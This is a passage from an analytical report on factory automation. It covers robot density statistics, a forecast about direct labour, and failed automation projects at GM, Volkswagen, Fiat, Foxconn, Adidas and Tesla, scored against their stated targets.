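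Still, Jaikumar compared systems that firms had designed for different purposes. Ayres describes small FMS that handled small batches of varied parts, and large ones that handled big batches with much less variety, often with no more machines. A firm that had bought the large kind would make few different parts however well it was managed. If American firms mostly bought that kind, some of the gap between 10 parts and 93 reflects their choice of system. That choice may itself have been poor management, but it is different from running a good system badly.

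Another possible explanation is that American firms were at an earlier stage of learning. Japan had about twice as many systems, and in 1984 the Office regarded virtually every FMS as a prototype. A single comparison cannot show whether American firms learned more slowly or started later.

Some American firms were ambitious. Ingersoll Milling Machine planned a $20 million system to make 25,000 different parts a year, 70 percent of them one at a time. Linking it to the company's other computer systems meant replacing 1,300 programs, which took two years. Ayres doubted in 1989 that the system had fully reached its goal, even after more than a decade of development.

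The count of 18 untended systems shows that untended machining had spread well beyond a single showpiece by 1986, but not how long the systems ran or how often someone had to intervene. Untended machining was still confined to a tiny part of industry. All 95 systems together had about 600 machines, while American factories alone had about two million machine tools.

### Automation and labour hours in car plants

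Metal cutting suits untended work because a machine can hold a block of metal firmly and cut it for a long time. Car assembly is much harder to automate. The International Motor Vehicle Program, a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared car plants around the world from 1986. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) report in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* that the researchers had visited 90 plants by May 1990, and that 70 had answered their survey. The comparison covered 62 plants, all making mass-market cars.

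To compare plants fairly, the researchers counted only the hours of actual work on a fixed list of "standard activities", because a plant that builds its own seats needs more hours per car than one that buys them. They then adjusted the hours to a standard car, allowing for size, options and how easy the body was to weld and paint, because a large car with many options takes longer to build than a small, plain one. They measured automation as the share of production steps that machines carried out.

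Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), who led the programme, gave these averages for 1989 in *The Machine That Changed the World*:

| | Japanese plants in Japan | Japanese plants in North America | American plants in North America | European plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 16.8 | 21.2 | 25.1 | 36.2 |
| Welding steps automated | 86% | 85% | 76% | 77% |
| Painting steps automated | 55% | 41% | 34% | 38% |
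| Assembly steps automated | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Womack, Jones and Roos estimated that automation accounted for about a third of the difference in productivity between plants. The Japanese plants in Japan were the most automated in welding and painting and needed the fewest hours per car. But the European plants were at least as automated as the American ones at every stage and needed 11 more hours per car.

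The most automated plant in the study, in Europe, had automated 48 percent of its steps. It needed 70 percent more labour per car than the most efficient plant, which was in Japan and had automated only 34 percent.

Womack, Jones and Roos found that badly organised high-technology plants added about as many technicians and service workers as they saved in assembly workers. The plants' complicated machinery also broke down, which left less time for making cars.

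MacDuffie and Krafcik explain the difference by contrasting mass production with "lean production", which Toyota pioneered. A mass producer keeps large stocks of parts and plenty of repair space, so a fault in one machine need not stop the rest of the plant. These buffers also let people ignore the fault. A lean producer keeps few buffers, so a fault quickly stops production and people have to find the cause.

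The two kinds of plant also install machines differently. In a mass-production plant, specialists or the supplier typically get a new machine working and then leave, taking much of what they learned with them. Lean plants often give this job to the workers who will operate the machine and keep improving it. Japanese plants call this "giving wisdom to the machine". Changing the dies of a press that stamps body panels used to take several hours in many plants, but most Japanese plants and a growing number of American ones had cut this to under ten minutes, often without a large investment.

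That is close to Jaikumar's explanation, and MacDuffie and Krafcik cite him for the point that firms can use flexible equipment rigidly. The agreement is reassuring because the two projects studied different industries and measured different things. But neither was an experiment. Well-run companies may both automate more and organise work better, so the estimate of one-third might not be what another company would gain by buying the same machines.

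Among the other influences that MacDuffie and Krafcik checked, the age of the product design had the largest effect, probably because engineers had made newer cars easier to build. Accounting for design age did not change their main results.

The study also covered only partly automated plants, so we can't tell from it whether a plant with 95 percent of its steps automated would need the same kind of workforce. No plant was close to that level, mainly because of final assembly. Even a plant that had automated every welding and painting step would still have had people doing nearly all the assembly.

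Lean production is also hard to combine with untended shifts. A machine that runs all night needs a stock of parts, and buffers between machines keep one breakdown from stopping the whole line. Lean plants try to keep these stocks small and rely on people to respond when something goes wrong. The plants that used automation best in 1989 were therefore not obviously moving toward running without people.

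### Did direct labour become insignificant?

In 1988 Ayres wrote that it seemed "quite clear" that direct labour in manufacturing would "decline to an insignificant level before the second or third decade" of the 21st century. Read literally, that means by 2010 or, at the latest, 2020, though he gave no threshold for "insignificant".

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 14 million production workers in manufacturing in 1980, 12 million in 2000 and 8 million in 2010. The number then recovered to about 9 million and was still near that level in the mid-2020s.

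The nine million include people who repair machines, move materials, clean the plant and load trucks, because the official category is not limited to direct labour. Even if half of the nine million do such work, about 4.5 million people still work on the product itself.

The forecast looks more accurate when judged by labour per unit of output. American manufacturing output roughly doubled between 1980 and 2007 and has changed little since. The number of production workers has fallen by about 36 percent since 1980, so each unit of output takes roughly a third as much labour as it did then. But much of the measured growth in output came from computers and electronics, where statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Labour per unit has fallen less in most other industries.

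Ayres may also have meant that direct labour would become a trivial cost. Production workers earn an average of somewhat under $60,000 a year, so nine million of them earn about half a trillion dollars. Those wages, excluding benefits, equal between a sixth and a fifth of the value that American manufacturers add to their materials. Even if half of the wages pay for indirect work, direct labour still accounts for almost a tenth of that value.

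| Measure | 1980 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| US production workers in manufacturing | about 14 million | about 9 million |
| Their share of all payroll jobs | about 15% | about 6% |
| Production workers per unit of output (1980 = 100) | 100 | about 32 |

The forecast has not come true on any of these measures. It is at least six years late counting from 2020, or 16 counting from 2010. On a generous reading, "third decade" includes all of the 2020s, which would leave the forecast open until 2030. Production workers would then have to become insignificant within about four years, after more than a decade in which their number barely fell. From 1980 to the mid-2020s, their number fell by about 1 percent a year. At that rate, it would take more than 170 years to equal 1 percent of today's payroll jobs.

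Ayres was right that factory employment would fall, and the fall was large, but robots probably caused only a small part of it. Between 2000 and 2005 the number of production workers fell by more than two million, while the number of robots in the country rose by about 50,000. If each robot did the work of two people, as Hunt and Hunt assumed, the new robots replaced about 100,000 workers, which is less than 5 percent of the decline. Other machinery, imports and the 2001 recession also reduced employment. A fall in factory employment is therefore weak evidence that factories are moving towards lights-out operation.

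### Five million robots

Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. The figures come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026 by the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's association. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China, almost 38,500 in the United States and 36,219 in Japan.

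The Federation expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is growth of about 7 percent a year between those dates, much less than the 35 to 45 percent that American forecasters expected in the 1980s.

The United States had 8.4 percent of the world's robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). That comes to about 390,000, roughly a tenth of the three to four million that Ayres calculated American manufacturing could eventually use. His estimate assumed one robot for every two semi-skilled machine operatives, and he thought it was much too high if robots worked around the clock, because fewer would then be enough.

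For comparisons between countries, the Federation uses robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics puts South Korea first, by a wide margin. These are its figures for 2024, with the number of employees per robot worked out from them:

| Country | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
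| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 |
| Singapore | 818 | 12 |
| Germany | 449 | 22 |
| Japan | 446 | 22 |
| United States | 307 | 33 |
| China | 166 | 60 |

Even in South Korea, manufacturers employ about eight people for every robot. These national averages show that plants with many robots and few people do not make up most of manufacturing in any of these countries, although individual plants of that kind may exist.

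Robot density depends as much on the number of employees as on the number of robots. The Federation had earlier given China a density of 470 for 2023, ahead of Germany and Japan. I-Connect007's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* reports a density of 166 for 2024, based on updated labour data from China's statistics bureau, and ranks the country 22nd in the world. It also reports that density rose 17 percent in a year, so the revised figure for 2023 must be about 142. The updated labour data therefore lowered the estimate for that year by about 70 percent.

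China had about two million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees implies a workforce of roughly 120 million. With that many workers, China can have far more robots than any other country and still have a low density. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American automation association A3, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly at its current pace of adoption.

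The same effect lowers Asia's average. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) gives Asia a robot density of 131, compared with 267 for Western Europe and 204 for North America, although Asia includes the two most robot-dense countries in the world.

### Why robot density does not measure untended hours

Two hypothetical plants with 100 employees each show that robot density does not measure untended operation. The first has 12 welding robots, which stop when the day shift goes home. Its robot density is 1,200 per 10,000 employees, about the same as South Korea's, but it has no untended hours. The second has ten machining centres and no robots. Workers load the machines in the evening, and the machines cut metal for ten hours with nobody there. This plant runs lights-out every night with a robot density of zero.

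The second plant is realistic. Assembly Magazine's *Lights-Out Automation* (2019) notes that firms can already set up machining centres to run unattended all night. Such machines can also save a lot of labour. A German study cited by Ayres found that one numerically controlled machining centre replaced two drilling machines, a milling machine and a boring machine. Robot density captures none of this because machining centres are not industrial robots.

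Plants like the first are also common. In the car plants of 1989, more welding robots would have raised robot density, but people would still have worked in the assembly hall.

Density can rise even when a factory becomes no more automated. If the first plant sends its packing work to a contractor outside manufacturing and cuts its payroll from 100 people to 80, its density rises from 1,200 to 1,500, even though its robots run the same hours beside the same welders.

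The International Federation of Robotics could not easily correct for this. It collects its data from nearly all robot suppliers, directly or through national associations, according to its *World Robotics Industrial Robots*. A supplier knows how many robots it sold, to which industry and often for what purpose, but it usually has no reason to record whether they run unattended at night.

### How many firms use robots

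Robots are also spread unevenly between firms, which averages don't show. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson, Beede and colleagues, 2022) used a US Census Bureau survey of several hundred thousand firms on technology use between 2016 and 2018. About 2 percent of all firms used robots. The share was higher in manufacturing but still below one in ten. Large firms were much more likely to use robots, so the share of workers employed at firms with robots was far higher than the share of firms that used them.

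European figures have the same pattern. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found in 2018 that 25 percent of large enterprises used robots, compared with 12 percent of medium-sized ones and 5 percent of small ones. These shares cover most of the business economy, not just factories, and include service robots such as automatic cleaners.

Hunt and Hunt's expectation that small firms would largely avoid robots therefore still held more than 30 years later. Small firms' low use of robots also matters for forecasts of how common lights-out factories will become, because most manufacturing firms are small. A forecaster who looked only at large car and electronics companies would greatly overestimate how many factories had even begun to use robots.

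But both surveys counted a firm that owned one robot as a user, just like a firm that owned a thousand. Neither measured how long the robots worked without people nearby.

### Who counts lights-out plants

No statistical office or industry association appears to publish a regular count of lights-out plants. The United Nations counted flexible manufacturing systems (FMSs) in the 1980s, but most of the systems in Jaikumar's sample had people attending them. China's government counts "smart factories", which can have workers on the floor.

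In 1989, Ayres thought the most direct measure of progress would be the percentage of manufacturing operations, including assembly, that computers carried out without workers intervening. But he noted that no reliable data on this percentage existed, and that even published figures on how many hours machines worked were very scarce.

Counting lights-out factories would first require a definition. *Assembly Magazine*'s "pure" definition is a fully automated facility where human hands never touch the product. By that standard, a machine shop that runs unattended every night does not qualify if workers clamp the parts in place during the day.

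Measuring untended hours would avoid much of this problem. A survey could ask how many hours each production hall ran in the past year with nobody on the floor, and how many times someone had to come in to restart it. Many plants could work this out from machine logs and shift rosters. Without such a survey, the evidence comes from individual plants, whose owners are more likely to publicise successful untended runs than failed ones.

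## Plants that missed their automation targets

Six companies have become standard examples of automation that failed. Four are car makers that tried to automate final assembly, where workers fit the engine, wiring, seats and trim into a painted body. The other two make electronics and shoes. Few of the six promised a factory without people, although later accounts often give that impression.

### General Motors: Hamtramck and Saginaw

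Around 1980, Japanese companies were selling small cars in the United States for less than General Motors (GM) could build them. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, thought robots would close the gap. "Automation came along just in time to save us," he said in 1980, according to the Tuck School of Business's *GM and the Great Automation Solution*.

In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" at Saginaw, Michigan. Armstrong and Shah write in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that the company imagined 4,000 robots running production there. Two years later The New York Times ran the headline "GM Factory of the Future Will Run with Robots", which Repenning and Kieffer (2025) recall in *A case study to consider for AI adoption*. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and set a target of 14,000 by 1990, according to Assembly Magazine.

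The showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck car plant, which opened in 1985 on the site of a demolished neighbourhood called Poletown. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless carriers called automated guided vehicles (AGVs), according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. GM always meant to staff the plant, and had won the city's support for the demolition by promising about 6,000 jobs.

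The Saginaw plant, called Vanguard, was far smaller. GM invested $52 million in it to make axles with 42 workers over two shifts. The 4,000 robots can't all have been intended for this plant, because $52 million would have allowed only $13,000 per robot, about a quarter of what one cost. Four thousand robots would also have been nearly two-thirds of all those in American factories at the end of 1982.

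Both plants belonged to a much larger programme, which the Tuck School puts at $40 billion to $45 billion. That sum covers more than robots. GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 on its whole car business, which includes new models and ordinary buildings. He added that the $34.7 billion planned for 1986 to 1989 would have been enough to buy Toyota and Nissan.

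At Hamtramck, painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars. Lines stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults, and computers sent wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) credits this description to the car-industry analyst Maryann Keller. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Results*, the automated guided vehicles often broke down, and the monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read. A year after opening, the plant was still working at half capacity.

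Poor sales probably explain some of that. Hamtramck built luxury cars that GM had just made much smaller, and buyers disliked them. Production of one of them, the Cadillac Eldorado, fell by roughly 70 percent between the 1985 and 1986 models, so even a faultless plant would have had spare capacity.

But weak demand can't explain why the plant needed so many people. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported in November 1986 that Hamtramck and another new GM plant nearby had substantially more workers and lower productivity than many older factories of GM's American competitors. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at several American car makers, thought GM had counted the direct labour it saved but forgotten the technicians it had to add, who cost more per head. Roger Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem."

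In 1988, six years after the announcement, Saginaw's machining area was working but its assembly area had barely reached the commissioning stage, as Kochan (1988) reported in *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts*. GM had not yet built the automated kitting system, which was to gather the parts for each axle. GM closed the plant in 1992.

By late 1986, GM had dropped its plan to build its next family cars, code-named GM10, without a fixed assembly line. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) were to carry each body between independent work stations, so that a car with a fault could wait at a station without holding up the others. GM returned to a conventional line because the computers and AGVs still had too many faults about a year before the cars were due in autumn 1987.

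GM also reduced the first stage of Saturn, its new small-car company, from 500,000 cars a year and about 6,000 workers to 200,000 cars and barely half as many workers. The original plan implied 83 cars per worker a year, and the reduced one about 67.

GM announced that November that it would close 11 plants and cut 29,000 jobs. Many of the assembly plants on the list were old and made models that GM was phasing out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Close 11 Midwest Plants, Cut 29,000 Jobs*, so the closures were not a retreat from automation.

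Hamtramck recovered, and its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology had improved production. The plant and most of its workforce stayed the same, so the recovery is unusually good evidence that the machines had been part of the problem. But managers were also making other improvements, so it doesn't show how much removing the machines helped.

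In 2018 GM announced that Hamtramck would stop production the following year because Americans were buying sport utility vehicles and pickups instead of the cars made there (Michigan Public, 2018). GM then converted the plant to build electric vehicles and renamed it Factory Zero.

A similar dispute about causes arose there in 2026, when GM laid off more than 1,000 workers and installed 50 new robots. Unions blamed the robots. Long (2026), in *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers*, thinks weak demand for electric vehicles is a much more likely explanation. Her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, generally favours automation, but the numbers support her view. To account for the layoffs, each robot would have had to replace 20 people, when the usual assumption in the 1980s was two. GM says the robots work alongside its staff, according to the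 Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*.

GM probably missed its target of 14,000 robots by a wide margin, because it would have needed nearly all of the roughly 16,000 robots that American car makers probably owned in 1990. The GM10 plan clearly missed its target. The Saginaw plan can't be judged against a deadline because GM does not seem to have set one, but the plant still had no working assembly area after six years, so it had not succeeded by any reasonable standard.

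### Volkswagen's Hall 54

Volkswagen (VW) also believed that automation explained Japan's success. *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (Heßler, 2014) describes how a VW delegation visited Japan in the early 1980s and was impressed by the robots. VW decided to automate 25 percent of final assembly in Hall 54, a new hall at its Wolfsburg plant, when the world average was below 5 percent. Japanese plants offered no example of this, since they still did almost all of their assembly by hand in 1989.

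VW saw its 25 percent automation target as a first step but did not promise a hall without workers. Newspapers wrote about a future factory without people, and the company repeatedly denied this in its staff magazine. Jürgens writes in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers* that VW negotiated the target with its works council and the metalworkers' union.

The VW hall opened in 1983 with five production lines. Most cars passed through a fully automated zone, while workers built special versions on a manual line. Machines installed the engine, gearbox, battery, fuel tank and exhaust, bent the brake lines into place and put the spare wheel in the boot. The union estimated the cost of VW's wider automation programme, which covered almost every stage of production, at billions of marks.

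VW needed 4,000 workers in the hall instead of 5,000. The 4,000 included 85 people with 18 months of extra training, who ran the lines and diagnosed faults, and 130 who maintained the machines. Another 60 did the very simple work of placing parts where the machines could take them.

The company expected few faults. According to a 1984 article in its staff magazine, the system had to work without a single error and monitor itself. But the lines stopped constantly. The engineer in charge said the robots worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and often it did not, because earlier stages of production had never needed to be so exact.

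In Hall 54, which engineers called "Hölle 54" (Hell 54), a fault as small as a bad screw could stop production. A robot would drive in a screw with a damaged thread that a worker would have thrown away. The automatic check then lit a red lamp and stopped the process, and a worker had to find and repair the fault.

Heßler attributes the failure to the robots' inability to judge unexpected situations from experience. Jürgens puts more weight on the number of models and options, which grew faster than VW's planners had expected. In his account, robots made up as little as 2.5 percent of the automatic equipment. Most of it was transfer machinery, which moves the product through a fixed series of stations and can handle only a few variants. If he is right, Hall 54 is strong evidence against rigid automation of a varied product but weaker evidence about robots.

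VW had to rebuild parts of the system within a few years, and it abandoned the concept in 1997. It installed parallel lines that could each build every version of the car, with many more robots than the old lines. About 33 percent of assembly steps were automated afterwards, and a guide told Heßler in 2014 that the share was about 30 percent.

VW kept its automation but made little further progress in automating assembly. About 73 percent of Wolfsburg's assembly workers did manual work on the product in 1978, and 69 percent still did in 2015. The company was still looking for assembly jobs to automate in 2019, when a robot in Dresden began fitting the roof lining of the electric Golf, according to Autocar Professional's *Volkswagen automates installation of headliner in the e-Golf* (2019).

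Robots now do most of the work of welding car bodies, but about two-thirds of final assembly at Wolfsburg was still manual three decades after Hall 54 opened. Repenning and Kieffer's statement that robots now do most of the work of assembling cars is therefore too broad.

VW reported in 1986 that it had automated 25 percent of assembly, which met its target, but it missed its targets for productivity and cost. Folker Weißgerber, one of the hall's main planners, said in 1993 that the attempt to perfect Taylorism, the division of work into small standard steps, had failed.

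In 1984, VW's staff magazine also wrote that within perhaps 20 years there could be an intelligent machine that observed its surroundings, analysed them and reacted. By 2004, factories had robots with cameras, but no machine that could replace Hall 54's fault-finders.

### Fiat's Cassino plant

Fiat tried something similar at Cassino, Italy, where it began building the Tipo, a small family car, in 1988. The company had welded car bodies with robots since the 1970s, and it hoped that machines in this "highly automated factory" would also do much of the final assembly.

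Fiat's experience with welding did not help it enough with assembly. Heßler, citing research by the Italian management scholars Arnaldo Camuffo and Giuseppe Volpato, reports that the tasks were too complex and the machines stood still too often. Productivity and quality were lower than Fiat had expected.

Fiat automated less of the final assembly at Melfi, the next large plant it built in Italy, and relied more on teams of workers. Its approach to automation had failed at Cassino, but it kept the plant open and made cars there for decades.

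Fiat's Cassino plant cannot be scored because the company does not seem to have published a dated target for the share of assembly steps to be automated or the hours of work per car. It is still a useful case because Fiat had the same trouble as VW with a different product and different engineers.

### Foxconn's million robots

The Taiwanese company Foxconn assembles iPhones and many other electronic products. In July 2011 its founder, Terry Gou, told workers at a company party in Shenzhen that Foxconn would increase its robots from 10,000 to 300,000 in the next year and to one million within three years. He said they would do simple jobs such as spraying, welding and assembly. Foxconn then had about a million employees. Wages in China were rising, and a series of suicides among Foxconn workers in 2010 had brought heavy criticism.

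Factories worldwide had about 1.15 million industrial robots at the end of 2011, and robot makers sold fewer than 600,000 more from 2012 through 2014. If Foxconn had bought all of those, it would still have been about 400,000 short of its target. It planned to make its own robots, called Foxbots, but it would have had to build more than the rest of the industry combined.

Foxconn was supposed to have 300,000 robots by 2012, but in 2013 its chairman, Terry Gou, said it had about 20,000. By 2016 the company had installed more than 40,000 in China, about 4 percent of its target of one million, and could make about 10,000 robots a year.

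The robots handled repetitive and dangerous jobs well enough, but assembling phones and tablets was harder. The technology news site The Information reported in 2020 that Apple and its suppliers had struggled for years to automate this work. Robots had trouble placing glue precisely enough, and they had trouble driving tiny screws because they could not detect when one was going in crooked. One Chinese manufacturing executive told the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei that robots often broke delicate and expensive components.

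Short product lives and seasonal demand made it harder to justify buying robots, even ones that could do the job. A car welding line can run for years with small changes, but a phone maker changes its design every year. It also hires large numbers of temporary workers for the busy months, and robots bought for the busiest month would stand idle for much of the year.

Gou scaled back his forecast in 2015. Early that year he expected robots to do 70 percent of assembly-line work within three years, but a few months later he spoke of 30 percent in about five years. Foxconn also began describing automation in stages, starting with single workstations, then whole lines, and finally entire factories.

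Automation did replace workers at some sites. A local official said in 2016 that Foxconn's factory in Kunshan, near Shanghai, had gone from 110,000 employees to 50,000 because of robots. The official may have overstated the robots' effect, because electronics companies were also moving work inland, where wages were lower, and demand for their products was changing. Foxconn had 40,000 robots, spread over many sites. Even if all of them had been in Kunshan, each would have had to replace one and a half people to account for the 60,000 lost jobs.

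Both dated targets were missed. The target of a million robots by 2014 is at least 12 years late, since a million would be about half of all the robots working in China in 2024. The main failure was in planning. Better grippers and cameras would have helped, but no advance in robotics could have supplied a million robots by 2014.

### Adidas's Speedfactories and a tool plant in Texas

Adidas makes nearly all its shoes through suppliers in Asia, where workers do a lot of cutting, stitching and gluing by hand. In 2015 it announced the Speedfactory, a small automated plant that would make running shoes near its customers. Shoes usually took many months to get from the designer to the shop, and Adidas wanted to respond to fashion faster and save on shipping.

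Adidas's first Speedfactory, in Ansbach, Germany, began production in 2016, and a second followed near Atlanta about a year later. The German company Oechsler ran both. Adidas planned to make about 500,000 pairs of shoes a year at each plant and expected the Atlanta plant to employ about 160 people. Adidas was selling more than 400 million pairs a year, so the two plants together would have made roughly a quarter of 1 percent of its shoes.

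Computer-controlled machines knitted and cut the uppers and joined them to the soles, but people still did some of the work. Kasper Rorsted, then Adidas's chief executive, said in 2017 that no machine could put the lace into a shoe, and that full automation was unlikely within five to ten years. The plants could make only a narrow range of shoes, mostly running shoes with knitted uppers. They could not make the leather shoes with rubber soles that were among the company's best-known products.

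In November 2019 Adidas announced that both factories would stop production by April 2020. It would move their manufacturing methods to two suppliers in Asia, which had spare capacity and could use the methods for more kinds of shoes. Its stated reasons were mostly strategic, although the plants' limited range was partly a technical problem. Adidas did not report a fall in demand for running shoes or a breakdown of the machines.

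The closure also weakened the original case for the project. If labour had become a trivial part of the cost, there would have been little reason to move the methods to Asia. But shoe suppliers there also had material makers, mould makers and experienced staff close by, and the rest of the industry did not move to Germany when the last step was automated there.

Rorsted's ten-year forecast, which runs to 2027, has held so far. The production plan can't be assessed because Adidas gave no firm date for reaching 500,000 pairs and does not seem to have published the plants' yearly output. No one at Adidas had promised a lights-out factory, but the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, counts the Speedfactories among the few prominent efforts to create one.

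In 2019, Stanley Black & Decker announced a $90 million plant in Fort Worth, Texas, to make Craftsman wrenches and sockets. The company hoped automation would let it make tools in the United States at a competitive price, though it still expected to employ about 500 people. The new machinery gave persistent trouble, and in March 2023 the company said it would close the plant, which then had 175 workers. Company-wide cost cutting also contributed to the closure, as tool sales had fallen after the pandemic.

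### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla built the Model 3 in Fremont, California, in the factory that had housed NUMMI, a joint venture between GM and Toyota. NUMMI had used relatively simple equipment and had the best productivity of any GM plant in the United States. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted a highly automated plant instead. In 2016 he told investors that people on a production line would slow it to "people speed". He said there would eventually be essentially no direct labour in the production process, only people who maintained and improved the machines, but he set no date for this.

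In August 2017 Tesla said it would be making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of that year and 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. It had hundreds of thousands of orders with deposits, so it could sell every car it made.

Tesla installed robots at its Fremont car factory and its Nevada battery factory, and it tried to automate much of the work that other car makers leave to people. An elaborate conveyor system brought parts to the Fremont line. Tesla made 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017 and about 2,400 in the fourth, when it was supposed to reach 5,000 a week.

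The first bottleneck was in Nevada, where machines combined battery cells into modules. Workers assembled modules by hand while Tesla did the redesign it had to make to parts of that line and rewrote much of its software. In April 2018, Musk said that the "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" at Fremont had not worked and that Tesla had removed it.

One robot placed a mat of glass fibre on top of each battery pack. It was bad at picking up the fluffy material and kept stopping the line. Engineers eventually tested the mat and found that it made no noticeable difference to the noise in the car, so they removed both the mat and the robot. In discussing GM, Repenning and Kieffer quote a student who said that there are few faster ways to lose money than automating a process you don't understand. That warning applies even more to this robot.

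That month Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his. Tesla put people back into parts of the process and built another, far less automated assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. In the last week of June 2018, Tesla made 5,031 Model 3s, about a fifth of them in the tent.

Tesla reached its target of 5,000 cars a week six months late when measured by a single week, and about a year and a half late when measured by its quarterly average. In the quarter after it first reached the target, it made about 53,000 cars, or 4,100 a week. Its quarterly average first exceeded 5,000 a week in the spring of 2019. It also missed its target of 10,000 a week in 2018.

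Tesla kept most of its robots, including those that welded the bodies. While it was removing conveyors at Fremont, it flew in new automated equipment from Europe for the battery factory. It later began casting large parts of the underbody in one piece, which eliminates hundreds of welds. Jürgens points out, however, that robots were already making those welds.

In 2023 Tesla patented an "unboxed" process, which would reorder the work to rely less on a single long assembly line. Jürgens cites a report that Tesla could build a car with about 10 hours of labour, and a projection that this might fall to one hour. He considers these gains uncertain because few car makers had introduced the new methods widely and data on their costs were lacking. He also thinks that reducing the number of versions of a car may do more for automation than any new machine, a view supported by VW's experience with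 Hall 54.

Of the six cases, Tesla's gives the clearest evidence of technical failure. Demand was strong, the product stayed the same, and output rose after the company removed some of the machines. But Tesla was inexperienced at mass production and was trying to do in months what usually takes other car makers much longer. If it had introduced the machines more slowly, it might have kept some of the ones it removed.

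### The marks

The table gives the due dates and marks, with the causes that the evidence best supports.

| Promise | Due | Mark | Main causes of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM: 14,000 robots | 1990 | Probable miss | Software, poor returns |
| GM: GM10 cars built without a fixed line | 1987 | Miss; GM dropped the plan | Software and AGV faults |
| GM: Saginaw axle plant with very few workers | No date | Unscorable | Slow commissioning |
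| VW: 25% of assembly automated in Hall 54 | 1983 | Hit, on VW's figure for 1986 | – |
| VW: higher productivity and lower cost in Hall 54 | No exact date | Miss; VW dropped the concept in 1997 | Stoppages, too many car versions |
| Fiat: better productivity and quality at Cassino | No date | Unscorable | Complex tasks, stoppages |
| Foxconn: 300,000 robots | 2012 | Miss | Impossible scale |
| Foxconn: one million robots | 2014 | Miss; slip of at least 12 years | Impossible scale, delicate work, changing products |
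| Adidas: 500,000 pairs a year per Speedfactory | No firm date | Unscorable | Narrow product range, strategy |
| Tesla: 5,000 Model 3s a week | End of 2017 | Miss; slip of 0.5 to 1.5 years | Too much automation, too fast |
| Tesla: 10,000 Model 3s a week | 2018 | Miss | The same |

### How failures become famous

The press was enthusiastic about these projects beforehand and critical afterwards. In June 1985 a reporter for the trade magazine WardsAuto predicted the death of the car assembly line, after dozens of interviews with executives, consultants and robot salesmen. A year later he wrote that the projects were failing, and the cover showed a robot on a psychiatrist's couch. In 1999 he was embarrassed by his prediction, since nearly every car plant still had a line. He wrote that no one now expected lights-out car factories even within 50 years. He may have overcorrected, because in 2016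 Musk was planning a hall without direct labour.

Later accounts also exaggerate some failures. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) gives a figure about twice as high as the Tuck School's. That is far too high for automation, though it might be roughly right for ten years of capital spending of every kind, since GM had spent $45 billion by 1986 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion by 1989, or about $80 billion in total. The blog also describes GM's goal as a factory with nobody in it but a security guard, which is inconsistent with a plant that GM had promised would employ thousands.

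The story of the robots that painted each other appears in WardsAuto, IndustryWeek, Lean Blog, and Repenning and Kieffer's article. At least one of them took it from Keller's book, and the others may have too, so they are not four independent observations. The story is probably true, but its popularity does not show how many cars the fault spoiled or how long GM took to fix it.

Toyota automated much of the final assembly at its Tahara plant around 1990, judged the result a failure and removed the equipment, according to Jürgens. Few popular accounts mention this, perhaps because they usually present Toyota as the company that knew better. Successes are also easy to overlook. According to the University of Texas at Austin project, GM built seven new factories between 1980 and 1987, but most of the stories are about one of them.

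Press coverage can make failure look much more common than it is. Suppose 100 companies automate a plant and 20 of them fail. If journalists write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear about ten failures and four successes. They will conclude that about 70 percent of such projects fail, when the true figure is 20 percent. Company publicity has the opposite effect. Nobody can estimate the true rate from famous cases without knowing how strong each bias is.

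Case reports are much better evidence of how automation fails than of how often it fails. They can show that a damaged screw stopped a line, or that a robot was doing a job no one needed. Similar trouble appeared at GM, VW, Fiat and Tesla over more than 30 years, so the cause is unlikely to be one incompetent manager or one bad supplier. To find out how often projects fail, researchers would have to list projects when the companies place their orders, before anyone knows the results, and then follow every one.

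## Plants that do run unattended

Some factories have run overnight with nobody on the floor since about 1980. The best-known ones belong to companies that sell automation and use their plants as showrooms, so most of the figures come from the sellers themselves. But reporters and customers have visited several of these plants, and there is enough detail to tell which work the machines do alone.

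### Fanuc's night shift

The Japanese company Fanuc makes robots, motors and controllers for NC machines at the foot of Mount Fuji. In May 1981 a new $45 million plant there was making 350 robots a month, as Cooper reported in *Brother Robot*. It ran around the clock with 30 robots, but staff were there for only eight hours a day. For the other sixteen, one employee watched the plant on video. Fanuc said it had already developed a robot to replace that employee.

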